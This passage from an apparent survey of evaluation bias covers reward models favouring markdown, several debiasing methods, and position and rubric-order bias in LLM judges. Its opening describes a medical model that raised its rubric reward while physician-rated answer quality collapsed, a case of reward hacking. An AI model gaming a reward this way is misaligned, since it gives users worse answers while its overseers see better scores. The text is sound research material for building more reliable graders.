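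*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a medical model whose answers became four times as long. Its score on the type of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Cutting the answers by 42% did not help. A third of the loss was recovered when groups of criteria had to be met together, so that easy points could no longer make up for a missed essential one. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their trained model beat its starting point when strong judges used the rubric, but lost to it when similar judges compared the answers without a rubric.

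These results concern length, coverage and repetitiveness, so they don't show that markup also grew. The training run in *Autorubric* is more relevant, since criteria on style, phrasing and format improved most, but it is much smaller.

### A separate score for format

One repair gives the format bonus a place of its own and then throws it away. Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea from earlier work on length. Their reward model has two outputs, or heads, $r^A$ for quality and $r^D$ for format. Training proceeds as usual on the sum $r^A + r^D$, so the two together have to explain which answers annotators preferred. A second loss steers the format information into one head:

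$$|\rho(r^A, n)| - \rho(r^D, n)$$

Here $n$ is the number of bold words or list items in each answer and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch. Minimising this loss pushes the quality head's correlation with formatting toward zero and the format head's toward one. After training, the developer discards $r^D$ and uses $r^A$ as the reward.

Fewer than 2% of the answers contained bold text, so the counts in most batches were almost all zero, which made the correlation unstable. With a light setting of the second loss, the preference for bold fell from 89% to 56%, but accuracy on the Chat part of RewardBench dropped from 98.3% to 84.2%. Grouping the formatted pairs into the same batches, and skipping the second loss where there was no formatting, solved most of this.

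| Reward model | Bold wins | Lists win | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Two heads, with grouping | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |

The two-headed model lost about a point on Chat and gained 4.6 on Reasoning. (The test set excludes pairs that differ in bold or lists, so the loss of a format shortcut can't lower these scores.)

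The method could in principle overcorrect. If formatted answers really are better on average, a quality score uncorrelated with formatting must penalize markup, and the plain version of an answer would start to beat the formatted one. Win rates of 50.5% and 53.0% show that this didn't happen here, but it could in a dataset where good answers are more consistently formatted.

When Zhang and colleagues ranked eight models with the debiased reward, all four Llama-based models fell and the other four rose.

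### Training on rewritten answers

Other repairs change the training data without targeting format specifically. Wu and colleagues had a model paraphrase each training answer and added a penalty proportional to $(r(y) - r(\tilde y))^2$, the squared difference between the scores of the original $y$ and the paraphrase $\tilde y$. Accuracy on the original RewardBench fell by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Average accuracy across all the altered versions rose by three to four points in three of the four categories and fell by two in Safety. Those averages cover many kinds of edit, so they don't show how much the penalty helped with format.

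*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) attaches two answers to an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. If the question is about train tickets, a bulleted answer and a prose answer about dense bread are equally useless, so the reward model learns not to favor the bullets. The training data also includes pairs in which a language model has improved or worsened one real quality, such as accuracy. With Gemma 2 9B as the base, average RewardBench accuracy rose from 79.1% to 85.5%, though accuracy on the Chat category fell by one point. The method needs no list of suspected biases, which is useful because nobody has a complete one. However, a reward model could learn to ignore bullets in irrelevant answers and still favor them in relevant ones. The published results don't isolate the effect of markdown.

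### Switching off format features

*SteerRM* describes a method for correcting a reward model without retraining it. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts a model's internal state into a much longer list of features, nearly all zero for any given token, and then converts the list back. Individual features often respond to something recognisable, and one in the study responds to the double asterisks around bold text.

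The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the reward model on 500 answers, each in a markdown and a plain version with the same words, and record the features in its first ten layers.
2. For each feature, compute how much more active it is on the markdown version, on average, and how much this difference varies between pairs.
3. Select the ten features that combine a large average difference with little variation.
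4. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, set those ten features to zero, translate the list back into an internal state and let the model continue from there.

Most of the leading format features were in layers 1 to 3, near the input, where one would expect a model to detect punctuation. The table gives the average RM-Bench accuracy of six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Better answer more elaborate | Same style | Worse answer more elaborate |
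|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| After | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |

The middle column is the best measure of the procedure's harm, because style can't help or hurt there, and it fell by only one point. The five-point loss in the first column mostly reflects a shortcut that no longer works, but a developer whose better answers are usually the formatted ones would still notice it. The gap between the outer columns shrank from 42 points to 29. Some of the remaining gap probably reflects a preference for length, which the procedure doesn't target.

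A cruder version, which subtracted the average difference between markdown and plain states without using an autoencoder, lowered overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. In one reward model it reversed the bias, so that accuracy was 21% when the better answer was more elaborate and 82% when the worse answer was.

Switching off features found in one reward model also helps others built on the same base model, but some lose more accuracy than others on pairs of answers in the same style. The researchers took the features from a Skywork reward model and switched them off in the other five. Accuracy rose in all five when the worse answer was the more elaborate one. On same-style pairs, it fell by about a point or less in two models, by about three points in two others, and from 73.8% to 63.4% in the fifth, Tulu.

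Using the autoencoder in training carries a further risk because it reconstructs the state imperfectly. In the layers used, passing the state through it without switching anything off changed the reward by roughly 0.7 to 1.1 points. The rankings mostly stayed the same, but PPO also uses the size of the reward, which RM-Bench does not test.

### Holding neurons at their median

Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons instead. Their method, CIRM, targets five features at once: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. It runs the reward model on 500 RewardBench items and computes the correlation between each neuron's activity at the last token and each feature. During scoring, it fixes the activity of the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations at the median.

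The reasoning comes from causal analysis. An answer $x$ affects the reward directly and also through these neurons, $m(x)$. Holding the neurons at the same value $m^*$ for both answers leaves only the direct part of the comparison:

$$r(x_1, m^*) - r(x_2, m^*)$$

CIRM has little effect on accuracy. RewardBench scores rose by 0.2 points for GRM and 0.1 for FsfairX, and RM-Bench scores changed by less than a point. It also does very little to reduce the preference for bold. When two answers differed in bold, GRM scored the one with more bold higher 65.3% of the time before the correction and 65.0% after. For FsfairX, the share rose from 67.1% to 68.3%. Gemma's answers contained 14.8 bold markers before DPO, 21.2 after DPO with the original GRM, and 20.1 after DPO with the corrected GRM, so CIRM prevented about a sixth of the increase.

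Scarce data may be the reason, as it was for the two-headed model. Bold differs between the two answers in only about 2% of RewardBench pairs, so the 500 items probably included very few examples for identifying the right neurons. A set of matched markdown and plain answers, like the one in *SteerRM*, would be natural to try. CIRM doesn't cover lists.

### What each repair requires

| Repair | Access to weights | New training | Other requirements |
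|---|---|---|---|
| Two-headed reward | Yes | Yes | A way to count each format feature |
| Paraphrase penalty | Yes | Yes | A model that paraphrases the training answers |
| Ties on unrelated questions | Yes | Yes | A strong model to write the added pairs |
| SteerRM | Yes | No | A sparse autoencoder for the same base model |
| CIRM | Yes | No | A few hundred answer pairs |

For a team already planning to train a reward model, the two-headed design is the best-supported option. It nearly eliminated the measured preference for bold and lists, with little downside. For a finished reward model with open weights, the evidence on markdown is better for SteerRM, provided someone has already published a matching autoencoder. None of the five methods works on a grader available only through an API. The remaining option there is to change the input, for instance by stripping the markup before scoring.

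## Which answer is shown first

Two answers still appear in some order after their markup is removed. A judge with position bias systematically prefers the answer in a particular position, so it may reply "A" both before and after the answers are swapped, ranking each above the other.

### How order can affect a verdict

Nearly all current language models use causal attention, so the model's internal state at each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In a pairwise prompt, the model therefore processes the first answer without any information about the second, but can compare the second with the first as it reads. The second answer is also closer to the point where the model writes its verdict, and models encode the distance between tokens. Nothing in the design makes the two positions equivalent, although these asymmetries needn't favour either answer.

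*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2025) attributes position bias to causal attention and the encoding of distance. The researchers changed open models to process the competing texts without a fixed order, and the models then judged more accurately.

The letters used to label the answers may also affect a judge's choice. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2024) tested 20 models on multiple-choice questions and found that they favoured particular option letters, mainly because they gave some letters a higher probability regardless of content. The usual swap test moves an answer from first to second place and also changes its label from A to B, so it can't separate a preference for a place from a preference for a letter. A tester could separate them by keeping the order and exchanging only the labels.

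The position a judge favours varies between models and studies. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues gave judges pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 kept its verdict on 65% of the pairs and favoured whichever answer came first on 30%. GPT-3.5 also leaned toward the first answer. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues found the opposite for ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. It favoured the second answer so strongly that, by choosing the order, they could make the weaker model Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions. The two teams used different prompts, so the direction of the bias probably depends on the prompt as well as the model.

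### Why close pairs flip most

In the study by Wang and colleagues, swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-4's verdict on 46% of the questions when it compared Vicuna with ChatGPT, but on only 5% when it compared Vicuna with Alpaca, a much weaker model. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) confirmed the pattern with many more judges in *Judging the Judges*, which is unrelated to Soumik's paper of the same name. They found that the difference in quality between two answers strongly affected whether the verdict stayed the same after the swap, while the length of the texts had little effect.

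As with markdown, a fixed lean can decide a close comparison but barely affects a clear one. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, a statistical method for combining the verdicts of people and LLM judges, describe a judge with two numbers. Let $\theta$ be the lead of answer A on quality, and let $\beta$ be the judge's lean toward the first place. The log-odds that A beats B are then

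$$\ell_{AB} = 2\theta + 2\beta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ell_{BA} = 2\theta - 2\beta$$

when A is shown first and second respectively. The quality term stays the same and the position term changes sign. Adding the two equations gives $\theta$, and subtracting them gives $\beta$. With only one order, a tester sees the sum $\theta + \beta$ and can't tell a good answer from a well-placed one.

With a judge that has $\beta = 0.5$, if A leads by $\theta = 0.3$, it wins 83% of the time when shown first and 40% when shown second. If A leads by $\theta = 2$, it wins 99% of the time when shown first and 95% when shown second. If a judge always returns its more likely verdict, swapping the answers changes that verdict exactly when $|\theta|$ is smaller than $|\beta|$.

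The probabilities from typed decision models fit this account. Lukassen and colleagues pooled the position test with most of their tests of other irrelevant cues. In the pooled results, 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Each additional 0.1 of confidence roughly halved the odds of a flip.

Whether a pair is close also depends on the judge. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested LLM judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark on which one answer is objectively correct. The flip rate of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 went the other way, from 3.8% to 2.2%. Opus picked the correct answer on about 96% of the JudgeBench items where it should have chosen a winner, compared with two thirds for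 Llama and GPT-4o-mini. A wrong solution is presumably an easy case for a judge that can see the mistake and a toss-up for one that can't. (Llama also repeated its own verdicts less reliably on JudgeBench, so the swap didn't cause all of the extra flips.)

### Four recent tests that seem to disagree

Four studies from 2026 measured position bias and came to very different results.

| Study | Pairs | Tie allowed | Before the verdict | Main result |
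|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soumik | 50 pairs of identical answers | Yes | A reason | At most 0.04 for five LLM judges |
| Norman and colleagues | 2,391 MT-Bench pairs | Yes | Built-in reasoning mostly off | 0.002 to 0.192 for 21 LLM judges |
| Lukassen and colleagues | 439 pairs from preference datasets | No | A short explanation from LLM judges, nothing from typed decision models | Excess of 1 to 6 per 100 for five LLM judges of 2026, 21 and 37 for two older ones, 8 to 24 for eight typed decision models |
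| *BayesJudge* | 1,000 pairs of news summaries | Yes | Nothing, one letter only | Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs |

These position bias figures are on different scales. Soumik uses the signed bias score, with the answer shown first as the target. Norman and colleagues define position bias as how far the win rate of the answer shown first is from 0.5. This is half as large as Soumik's score when there are no ties, so his 0.04 would be 0.02 by their definition. For their excess, Lukassen and colleagues count changes beyond chance in either direction.

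Three of the four studies tested GPT-4o, so it can serve as a common reference. Measured as distance from 0.5, its position bias was at most about 0.02 on Soumik's identical answers and 0.045 on MT-Bench. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, moving an answer from first to second place lowered its win rate by 22 or 23 points, or a distance of about 0.11. This fivefold range for a single judge suggests that differences in set-up explain much of the disagreement between the studies.

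### Identical answers and the option to tie

Two identical answers are an ideal test of position bias only if the judge has to choose one, because then nothing but position can decide the choice. Soumik's judges could declare a tie, which is an easy verdict for a judge that detects that the texts are the same.

The model in *BayesJudge* can express this. It gives ties a parameter of their own, $\tau$, and sets the chances of first, tie and second in the ratio

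$$e^{\theta+\beta} : e^{\tau} : e^{-\theta-\beta}$$

when answer A is first. Let $\theta = 0$, since the answers are identical, and $\beta = 0.5$ as before. If the judge has to choose, it picks the first answer 73% of the time, and Soumik's score would be +0.46. If it may tie and is strongly inclined to, with $\tau = 5$, the score falls to less than +0.01. The lean toward the first place is the same in both cases, but the ties hide it.

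Soumik concludes from the identical pairs that position bias has become negligible, probably because of better instruction tuning, but the same paper contains evidence that order still matters. Soumik also had the judges compare 400 real MT-Bench pairs in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. The table compares the resulting counts with those from a single call in the original order.

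| Judge | Ties, one order | Ties, both orders | Wins lost by the first answer | Wins lost by the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 54 | 34 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 51 | 28 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98 | 131 | 22 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 67 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 83 | 48 | 30 |

(Nine pairs are missing from GPT-4o's count for both orders, so some of its losses may not be real.)

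Depending on the judge, 8% to 20% of the pairs no longer had a winner when judged in both orders. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28 of the removed wins had gone to the answer shown first and only six to the answer shown second, which suggests that it favors the first answer. Soumik distinguishes position bias on the controlled pairs from sensitivity to order on real ones, but the real pairs are the more relevant test for someone who wants to use the judge.

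Norman and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Flash conflict with Soumik's much less than they appear to. Norman and colleagues give the model a position bias of 0.125, one of the highest in their study, and report that it changed 12.2% of its MT-Bench verdicts when the answers were swapped. That rate is fairly close to Soumik's, where 8.5% of pairs lost their winner.

### Judges that repeat themselves perfectly

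Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges in March and April 2026 at temperature zero, and 17 of them also judged each pair several times. The table shows some of the MT-Bench results. The last column gives the share of runs that matched the judge's majority verdict.

| Judge | Reported position bias | Flip rate after a swap | Runs matching the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 99.5% |
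| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 99.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 8.8% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 96.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 96.1% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 94.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 95.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 97.9% |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always gave the same verdict when given the same prompt again, yet they were the two most biased judges. Norman and colleagues call this the consistency-bias paradox, but a judge can be both consistent and biased. A program that always prints "A" would give the same verdict every time and have the largest possible position bias.

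Minimax M2.7 flipped almost as often as Qwen, but its position bias was only a tenth as large. Its rate of agreement with its own majority verdict implies that two runs on the same prompt differ on roughly 11% of pairs, so most of its flips would have happened without swapping the answers. Variation between runs accounts for nearly all of Kimi K2.5's flips.

The size of the largest biases is in doubt, however. Without ties, only pairs whose verdict flips when the order is swapped can move the win rate of the answer shown first away from 0.5, so the bias can be at most half the flip rate. For Qwen, that limit is 0.095, but the reported bias is 0.192. The reported biases of nine of the 17 judges exceed their limits.

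Ties could explain the excess if Norman and colleagues counted them as verdicts that the first answer didn't win. A judge that declares a tie 20% of the time and splits the rest evenly would pick the first answer 40% of the time, an apparent bias of 0.10, even though it prefers neither position. The reported biases may instead be the difference between the two positions' win rates, which is twice the distance from 0.5. This seems more likely, because the three largest biases nearly equal the flip rates, as they would if almost every flip favored the same position. The bias of Gemini 2.5 Flash would then be about 0.06 by the stated definition. The flip rates don't have this problem, and they show that swapping the answers changed about one in nine of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts.

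Newer judges were somewhat less biased on average. The ten recent frontier and open models had an average bias of 0.036, compared with 0.062 for the other eleven. But release date and size were poor predictors of an individual model's bias. GPT-5.4 had a larger bias than both GPT-4o and its own smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini (0.013). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest bias, at 0.002, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second largest.

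Norman and colleagues predicted that three models with built-in reasoning would all stay below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The researchers had turned reasoning off for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 and limited it to 128 tokens for Gemini, so the result doesn't show that reasoning fails to help.

### The LLM judges of late 2026

Lukassen and colleagues found the clearest improvement over time. They gave the same 439 pairs to two judges from the 2024 literature and five from 2026, and asked each for a short explanation followed by A or B. The last column shows how much an answer's win rate changed when it moved from first to second place, with the figure for the better answer of each pair listed before the figure for the worse one.

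| LLM judge | Excess per 100 | 95% interval | Change from moving to second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37 | 32 to 42 | −42, −36 |
| GPT-4o | 21 | 17 to 25 | −22, −23 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 2 to 10 | −6, −8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 2 to 9 | −2, +1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 1 to 5 | 0, −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | 1 to 6 | 0, +1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | −1 to 3 | −2, 0 |

None of the five 2026 judges showed a bias under the researchers' rule, which requires the whole interval to lie above 5. But the intervals for Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 reach 10 and 9, so those two could still have a bias large enough to matter.

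The low figures are more convincing because these judges had no tie option and so couldn't avoid a close decision. The prompt may also have helped by having them write about both answers before choosing. It told them to ignore the order too, but that instruction isn't enough on its own, since GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o also received it and flipped far more often.

### Typed decision models

A typed decision model receives the material to be judged and one or more questions, each with a fixed set of options, and returns only probabilities. Most are language models fine-tuned for this purpose. Perplexity, for example, built its Decider by replacing the text output of Qwen3.8-27B with an output for decisions. The models appeared in September and October 2026 and are attractive mainly because they are cheaper and faster than LLM judges. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, a typical LLM judge from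 2026 cost 37 times as much as a typical typed decision model and took six times as long.

All eight models that the researchers tested had a position bias by their rule.

| Typed decision model | Excess per 100 | 95% interval | Change from moving to second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1 4B | 24 | 20 to 29 | +19, +17 |
| Kev 4B | 19 | 15 to 23 | +7, +16 |
| Clef Flash | 19 | 16 to 23 | +14, +12 |
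| Solar Decide | 15 | 11 to 20 | −14, −17 |
| Clef | 14 | 11 to 17 | +7, +9 |
| D1 | 12 | 9 to 16 | −8, −11 |
| Jev 1.13 | 8 | 6 to 11 | +5, +6 |
| Perplexity Decider | 8 | 5 to 10 | 0, 0 |

Five of the models leaned toward the answer shown second and two toward the one shown first. Perplexity Decider had no overall lean, although swapping the order changed 8 more verdicts out of 100 than expected by chance. The order affected its verdicts in opposite directions on different pairs, so the effects cancelled out.

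The result for Jev is in line with two earlier studies, which found that swapping the answers flipped between 3.7% and 11.1% of its verdicts. The pattern across models also held when the layout of the request changed. Seven of the eight models still met the rule when each answer had its own field, and all eight did when each criterion had its own question.

When both options have a probability of 50%, three of the models always return the one listed first. This could have made some of these biases look larger or smaller than they are, but the researchers treated such answers as no verdict. A developer who used the returned option would add a small preference for the first answer.

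Swapping the order of the answers can also change a typed decision model's probability without changing its verdict. For the median model, this happened on about a fifth of the prompts, with the probability moving by more than 0.10. Sending the same prompt again typically moved it by only 0.003. These shifts don't affect a count of wins, but they matter when the probability is used as a score or a reward.

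It isn't clear why these models are more biased than the LLM judges. Perplexity Decider and Clef both derive from Qwen3.8-27B, so they can be compared with it. Qwen had an excess of 6 as an ordinary LLM judge, Perplexity Decider had 8, and Clef had 14. The conversion seems to have added bias to Clef, but not clearly to Perplexity Decider. Lukassen and colleagues list four possible causes that their test can't separate: the fine-tuning, the form of the request, the missing explanation and the way the verdict is read out. Asking Qwen3.8-27B for only a letter would be an easy way to test the effect of the missing explanation.

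### Claude Haiku 4.5 on news summaries

Among recent papers, *BayesJudge* reports the strongest bias from answer order. Zhang and colleagues had three LLM judges compare 1,000 pairs of machine-written summaries of news articles, with each pair shown in both orders. The prompt asked for a single letter, with C for a tie, and did not mention the order.

| Judge | Verdict changed with the order | First summary both times | Second summary both times | Other changes |
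|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

The content had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5's choices. The researchers estimate its $\beta$ at −2.35, where a negative value means the judge favors the summary shown second. If two summaries are equally good and the judge picks a winner, the first has odds of $e^{-4.7}$, or about a 1% chance of winning. That chance is 24% for GPT-4o-mini ($\beta$ = −0.57) and 45% for DeepSeek ($\beta$ = −0.11).

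Norman and colleagues had tested the same Claude model on MT-Bench, where it changed only 12.3% of its verdicts after the answers were swapped. The summaries were probably harder to judge. Each pair summarises the same article, so the two texts share much of their content, and even the human annotators often disagreed about which was better. Many of these pairs are therefore close in quality, and judges change their verdicts most often on such pairs.

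Closeness alone can't explain a rate of 91%, though, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed only 14% of its verdicts on the same pairs with the same prompt. Requiring a single-letter answer may have affected Claude more than the others. A judge that writes nothing before its verdict has no chance to work out which summary is better, and it may fall back on a default such as "B", which the swap test would record as a preference for the second place. The tie option didn't prevent this, so allowing ties reduces the measured bias only if the judge uses them.

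No published study appears to have separated these explanations. A direct test would give Claude Haiku 4.5 both the summaries and the MT-Bench pairs, each with the one-letter prompt and with a prompt that asks for an explanation. If the bias appeared on both sets with the one-letter prompt, the prompt would be the cause, but if it appeared only on the summaries, the cause would be the material.

Results for the two Gemini models also conflict. In Soumik's MT-Bench data, Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias toward the first answer is at least as strong as Gemini 2.5 Flash's, whereas Norman and colleagues report almost no bias for Pro and a large one for Flash. They allowed Pro a little reasoning and Flash none, while Soumik describes no such restriction. These limits could explain Flash's higher figure in their study, but they don't explain why Pro showed almost no bias.

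### What a tester can assume about an untested judge

The safest assumption about an untested pairwise judge is that answer order changes some of its verdicts, in an unknown direction. This holds even if the model is recent or large, a sibling model did well, or the judge gives the same verdict every time a prompt is repeated, since published results include a counterexample to each of these signs of stability. An earlier test of the same model isn't enough either if it used other pairs or another prompt. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed moderately stable as a judge on MT-Bench but was useless on summaries.

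Swapping the order of the answers will probably change only a few verdicts per 100 beyond chance for a leading LLM judge from late 2026 that explains its verdict, on a mixed set of pairs. The number is likely to be higher for a typed decision model, for a judge that may reply only with a letter, and on any set where the answers are hard to tell apart.

Even a small order effect can reverse the ranking of two similar models. If swapping the answers changes 6 of 100 verdicts, and every change favours the answer shown first, a model whose answers always come first has a win rate three points higher than in a test with balanced order. In the *BayesJudge* data, always showing one model's summaries first would have lowered its win rate by about 40 points.

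A tester can find out which case applies by running a swap test with the final prompt on a sample of the pairs the judge will compare, including a realistic share of close ones. Even with 439 pairs, the intervals for the 2026 judges extended two to four points on either side of the estimate. A few dozen pairs would therefore reveal a bias as large as Claude Haiku 4.5's on summaries but could easily miss a six-point bias.

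## The order of score levels and criteria in a rubric

Even when a judge sees one answer at a time, its prompt may contain a list whose order matters. A rubric for the bread answer might describe five levels, from "1: names no plausible cause" to "5: names the main causes and explains each". The judge has to pick the description that fits best, which is in effect a multiple-choice question. Language models often favour an option for its letter or its place in the list, and a judge could treat score levels the same way.

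Rubrics normally list the score levels from 1 to 5, so level 5 comes last. If a judge gives many fives, it may favor whichever level is listed last, or the answers may be good. To find out which, a tester has to reorder the levels while keeping each number attached to its description.

### Ten orders of a five-level rubric

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, did this with six open-weight judges. (They are not the team behind *Inside the Unfair Judge*.) The judges scored chat answers from MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench, stories from a dataset called HANNA, and news summaries from one called SummEval. Each item went to the judge ten times, with the levels in these orders:

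| Forward rotations | Reverse rotations |
|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 5 | 5 4 3 2 1 |
| 2 3 4 5 1 | 4 3 2 1 5 |
| 3 4 5 1 2 | 3 2 1 5 4 |
| 4 5 1 2 3 | 2 1 5 4 3 |
| 5 1 2 3 4 | 1 5 4 3 2 |

Each row moves the first level of the row above to the end. Every level therefore appears in each place once across the five forward rotations and once across the five reverse rotations. If a judge gave an answer a 4 in all ten calls, it would pick each place twice. The same holds for any other level, so a judge that follows only the descriptions picks each place 20% of the time, however good or bad the answers are.

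The table shows how often the judges picked the first and last places on the two datasets that also have human scores.

| Judge | HANNA, first | HANNA, last | SummEval, first | SummEval, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2% | 20.6% | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4% | 24.3% | 18.4% | 22.9% |
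| Gemma-3-12B | 21.3% | 24.9% | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.9% | 29.3% | 11.5% | 31.4% |

On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the score level listed last 31.4% of the time, 11.4 points above the neutral rate. The order must therefore have determined at least one in nine of its scores. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, and GPT-OSS-120B was nearly neutral. All six judges received the same prompts, so the direction of the bias depends on the model. The prompt asked for written feedback before the score, which evidently isn't enough to prevent the bias.

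Xu and colleagues also estimate the lean as a bonus for each place. In their model, the probability that the judge picks level $\ell$ for item $i$ when it stands in place $s$ is proportional to $e^u$, with

$$u = \gamma_{i\ell} + \beta_\ell + \alpha_s$$

Here $\gamma_{i\ell}$ measures how well the level fits the item, $\beta_\ell$ is the judge's general tendency to choose that level, and $\alpha_s$ is the bonus for the level's position in the rubric. The standard deviation of the five position bonuses is 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B. For Gemma, a position one standard deviation better than average roughly doubles the odds that the judge chooses the level listed there. As with the order of two answers, position is most likely to change the result when the choice is close.

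Position bias remains even when the rubric has only two levels. In that case, Cramér's V, the measure used to compare rubrics of different sizes, equals the difference between the shares of choices that go to each position. It averaged 0.17 for both Gemma models, which corresponds to a split of about 59% to 41%. Five of the six judges were least biased with three or five levels.

Gemma-3-27B appeared to do worst with nine levels. On HANNA and SummEval, the only datasets tested with nine levels, its average bias rose by about half, from about 0.15 with five levels to 0.22. Its five-level average across all datasets was 0.11, but comparing 0.22 with that figure overstates the increase because this judge was more biased on HANNA and SummEval.

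### Several criteria in one prompt

Many rubrics ask for scores on several criteria, which have to be listed in some order. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of this order separately, with a prompt that named the criteria, briefly described each and asked for a score from 1 to 5 on every one. The prompt didn't describe the individual score levels, so the order of the levels couldn't affect the results. The researchers rotated the six criteria for HANNA and the four for SummEval in the same balanced way, which required twelve orders for HANNA and eight for SummEval.

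A criterion's position in the rubric affected its score in 58 of 60 judge-criterion pairs. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and dataset, and reached 0.80 points for one criterion scored by Qwen3.5-9B. These figures are slightly too large because chance alone produces some gap between the highest and lowest of several averages. Qwen3.5-9B scored the engagement of stories 0.52 points above its average for that criterion when engagement came first, and 0.25 points below when it came fourth.

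GPT-OSS-120B was nearly neutral to the order of score levels but had average gaps of 0.25 and 0.30 points for the order of criteria. Passing a test of one order therefore doesn't mean a judge will pass a test of the other.

One possible cause is that the judge writes its scores one after another. When it scores the fourth criterion, its first three scores are already in the context, and high or low early scores could influence later ones. Scoring each criterion in a separate call would prevent this and leave no order to choose, but it would multiply the number of calls by the number of criteria.

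### When the top answer changes

If a judge scores every story with engagement listed first, and this order adds half a point to each score, the ranking of the stories stays the same. The extra half point matters when someone reads the scores as absolute grades or compares them with scores from another prompt. The ranking changes only if the order affects some stories more than others.

Xu and colleagues found that averaging over different orders of the score levels often changes which answer a judge ranks first. In three of their datasets, each prompt has answers from four models. The researchers ranked the four answers by average score over ten balanced orders of the levels, and again by average score over ten calls with the usual order. The top answer differed between the two rankings on 15% to 29% of MT-Bench prompts, 16% to 36% of Vicuna prompts and 26% to 41% of SummEval prompts, depending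 on the judge.

Changing the order changed GPT-OSS-120B's top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts, even though the model barely favored any position on average. The order seems to raise some of its scores and lower others, and these shifts cancel out in the average.

Ties probably account for part of these changes. At temperature zero, ten calls with the same order usually return the same whole number, and on a five-point scale, two or more of the four answers will often tie for the highest score. The average over ten different orders is usually a fraction, such as 4.1 or 3.9, and separates answers that had been tied. In these cases, the original top answer had been picked arbitrarily from the tied answers. A stricter test would compare two single orders, count only the prompts with a clear winner in both, and subtract the changes that occur when the same order is repeated.

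The result still matters for a system that returns the highest-scoring of several answers, because such a system has to break ties. But the 15% to 41% range is better read as an upper estimate of how often the order changes a clear choice.

### Averaging over several orders

Each score level appears in the same set of positions across the ten orders, so averaging the scores prevents a fixed bonus for a position from favouring one level. This takes ten calls per answer. Xu and colleagues compared this balanced method with averaging over ten random orders and over ten calls in the usual order, measuring how well each average correlated with human scores.

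Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. The difference in correlation was at most 0.015, and in ten of twelve comparisons its 95% interval included zero. The table shows how much the balanced method gained over the usual order, next to the spread of each judge's place bonuses.

| Judge | Spread of place bonuses | Gain in correlation, HANNA | Gain in correlation, SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
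| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.40 | +0.075 | +0.083 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.15 | +0.021 (not significant) | +0.018 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.23 | −0.009 (not significant) | +0.050 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.26 | +0.076 | +0.011 (not significant) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.52 | −0.004 (not significant) | +0.035 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.72 | +0.070 | +0.027 |

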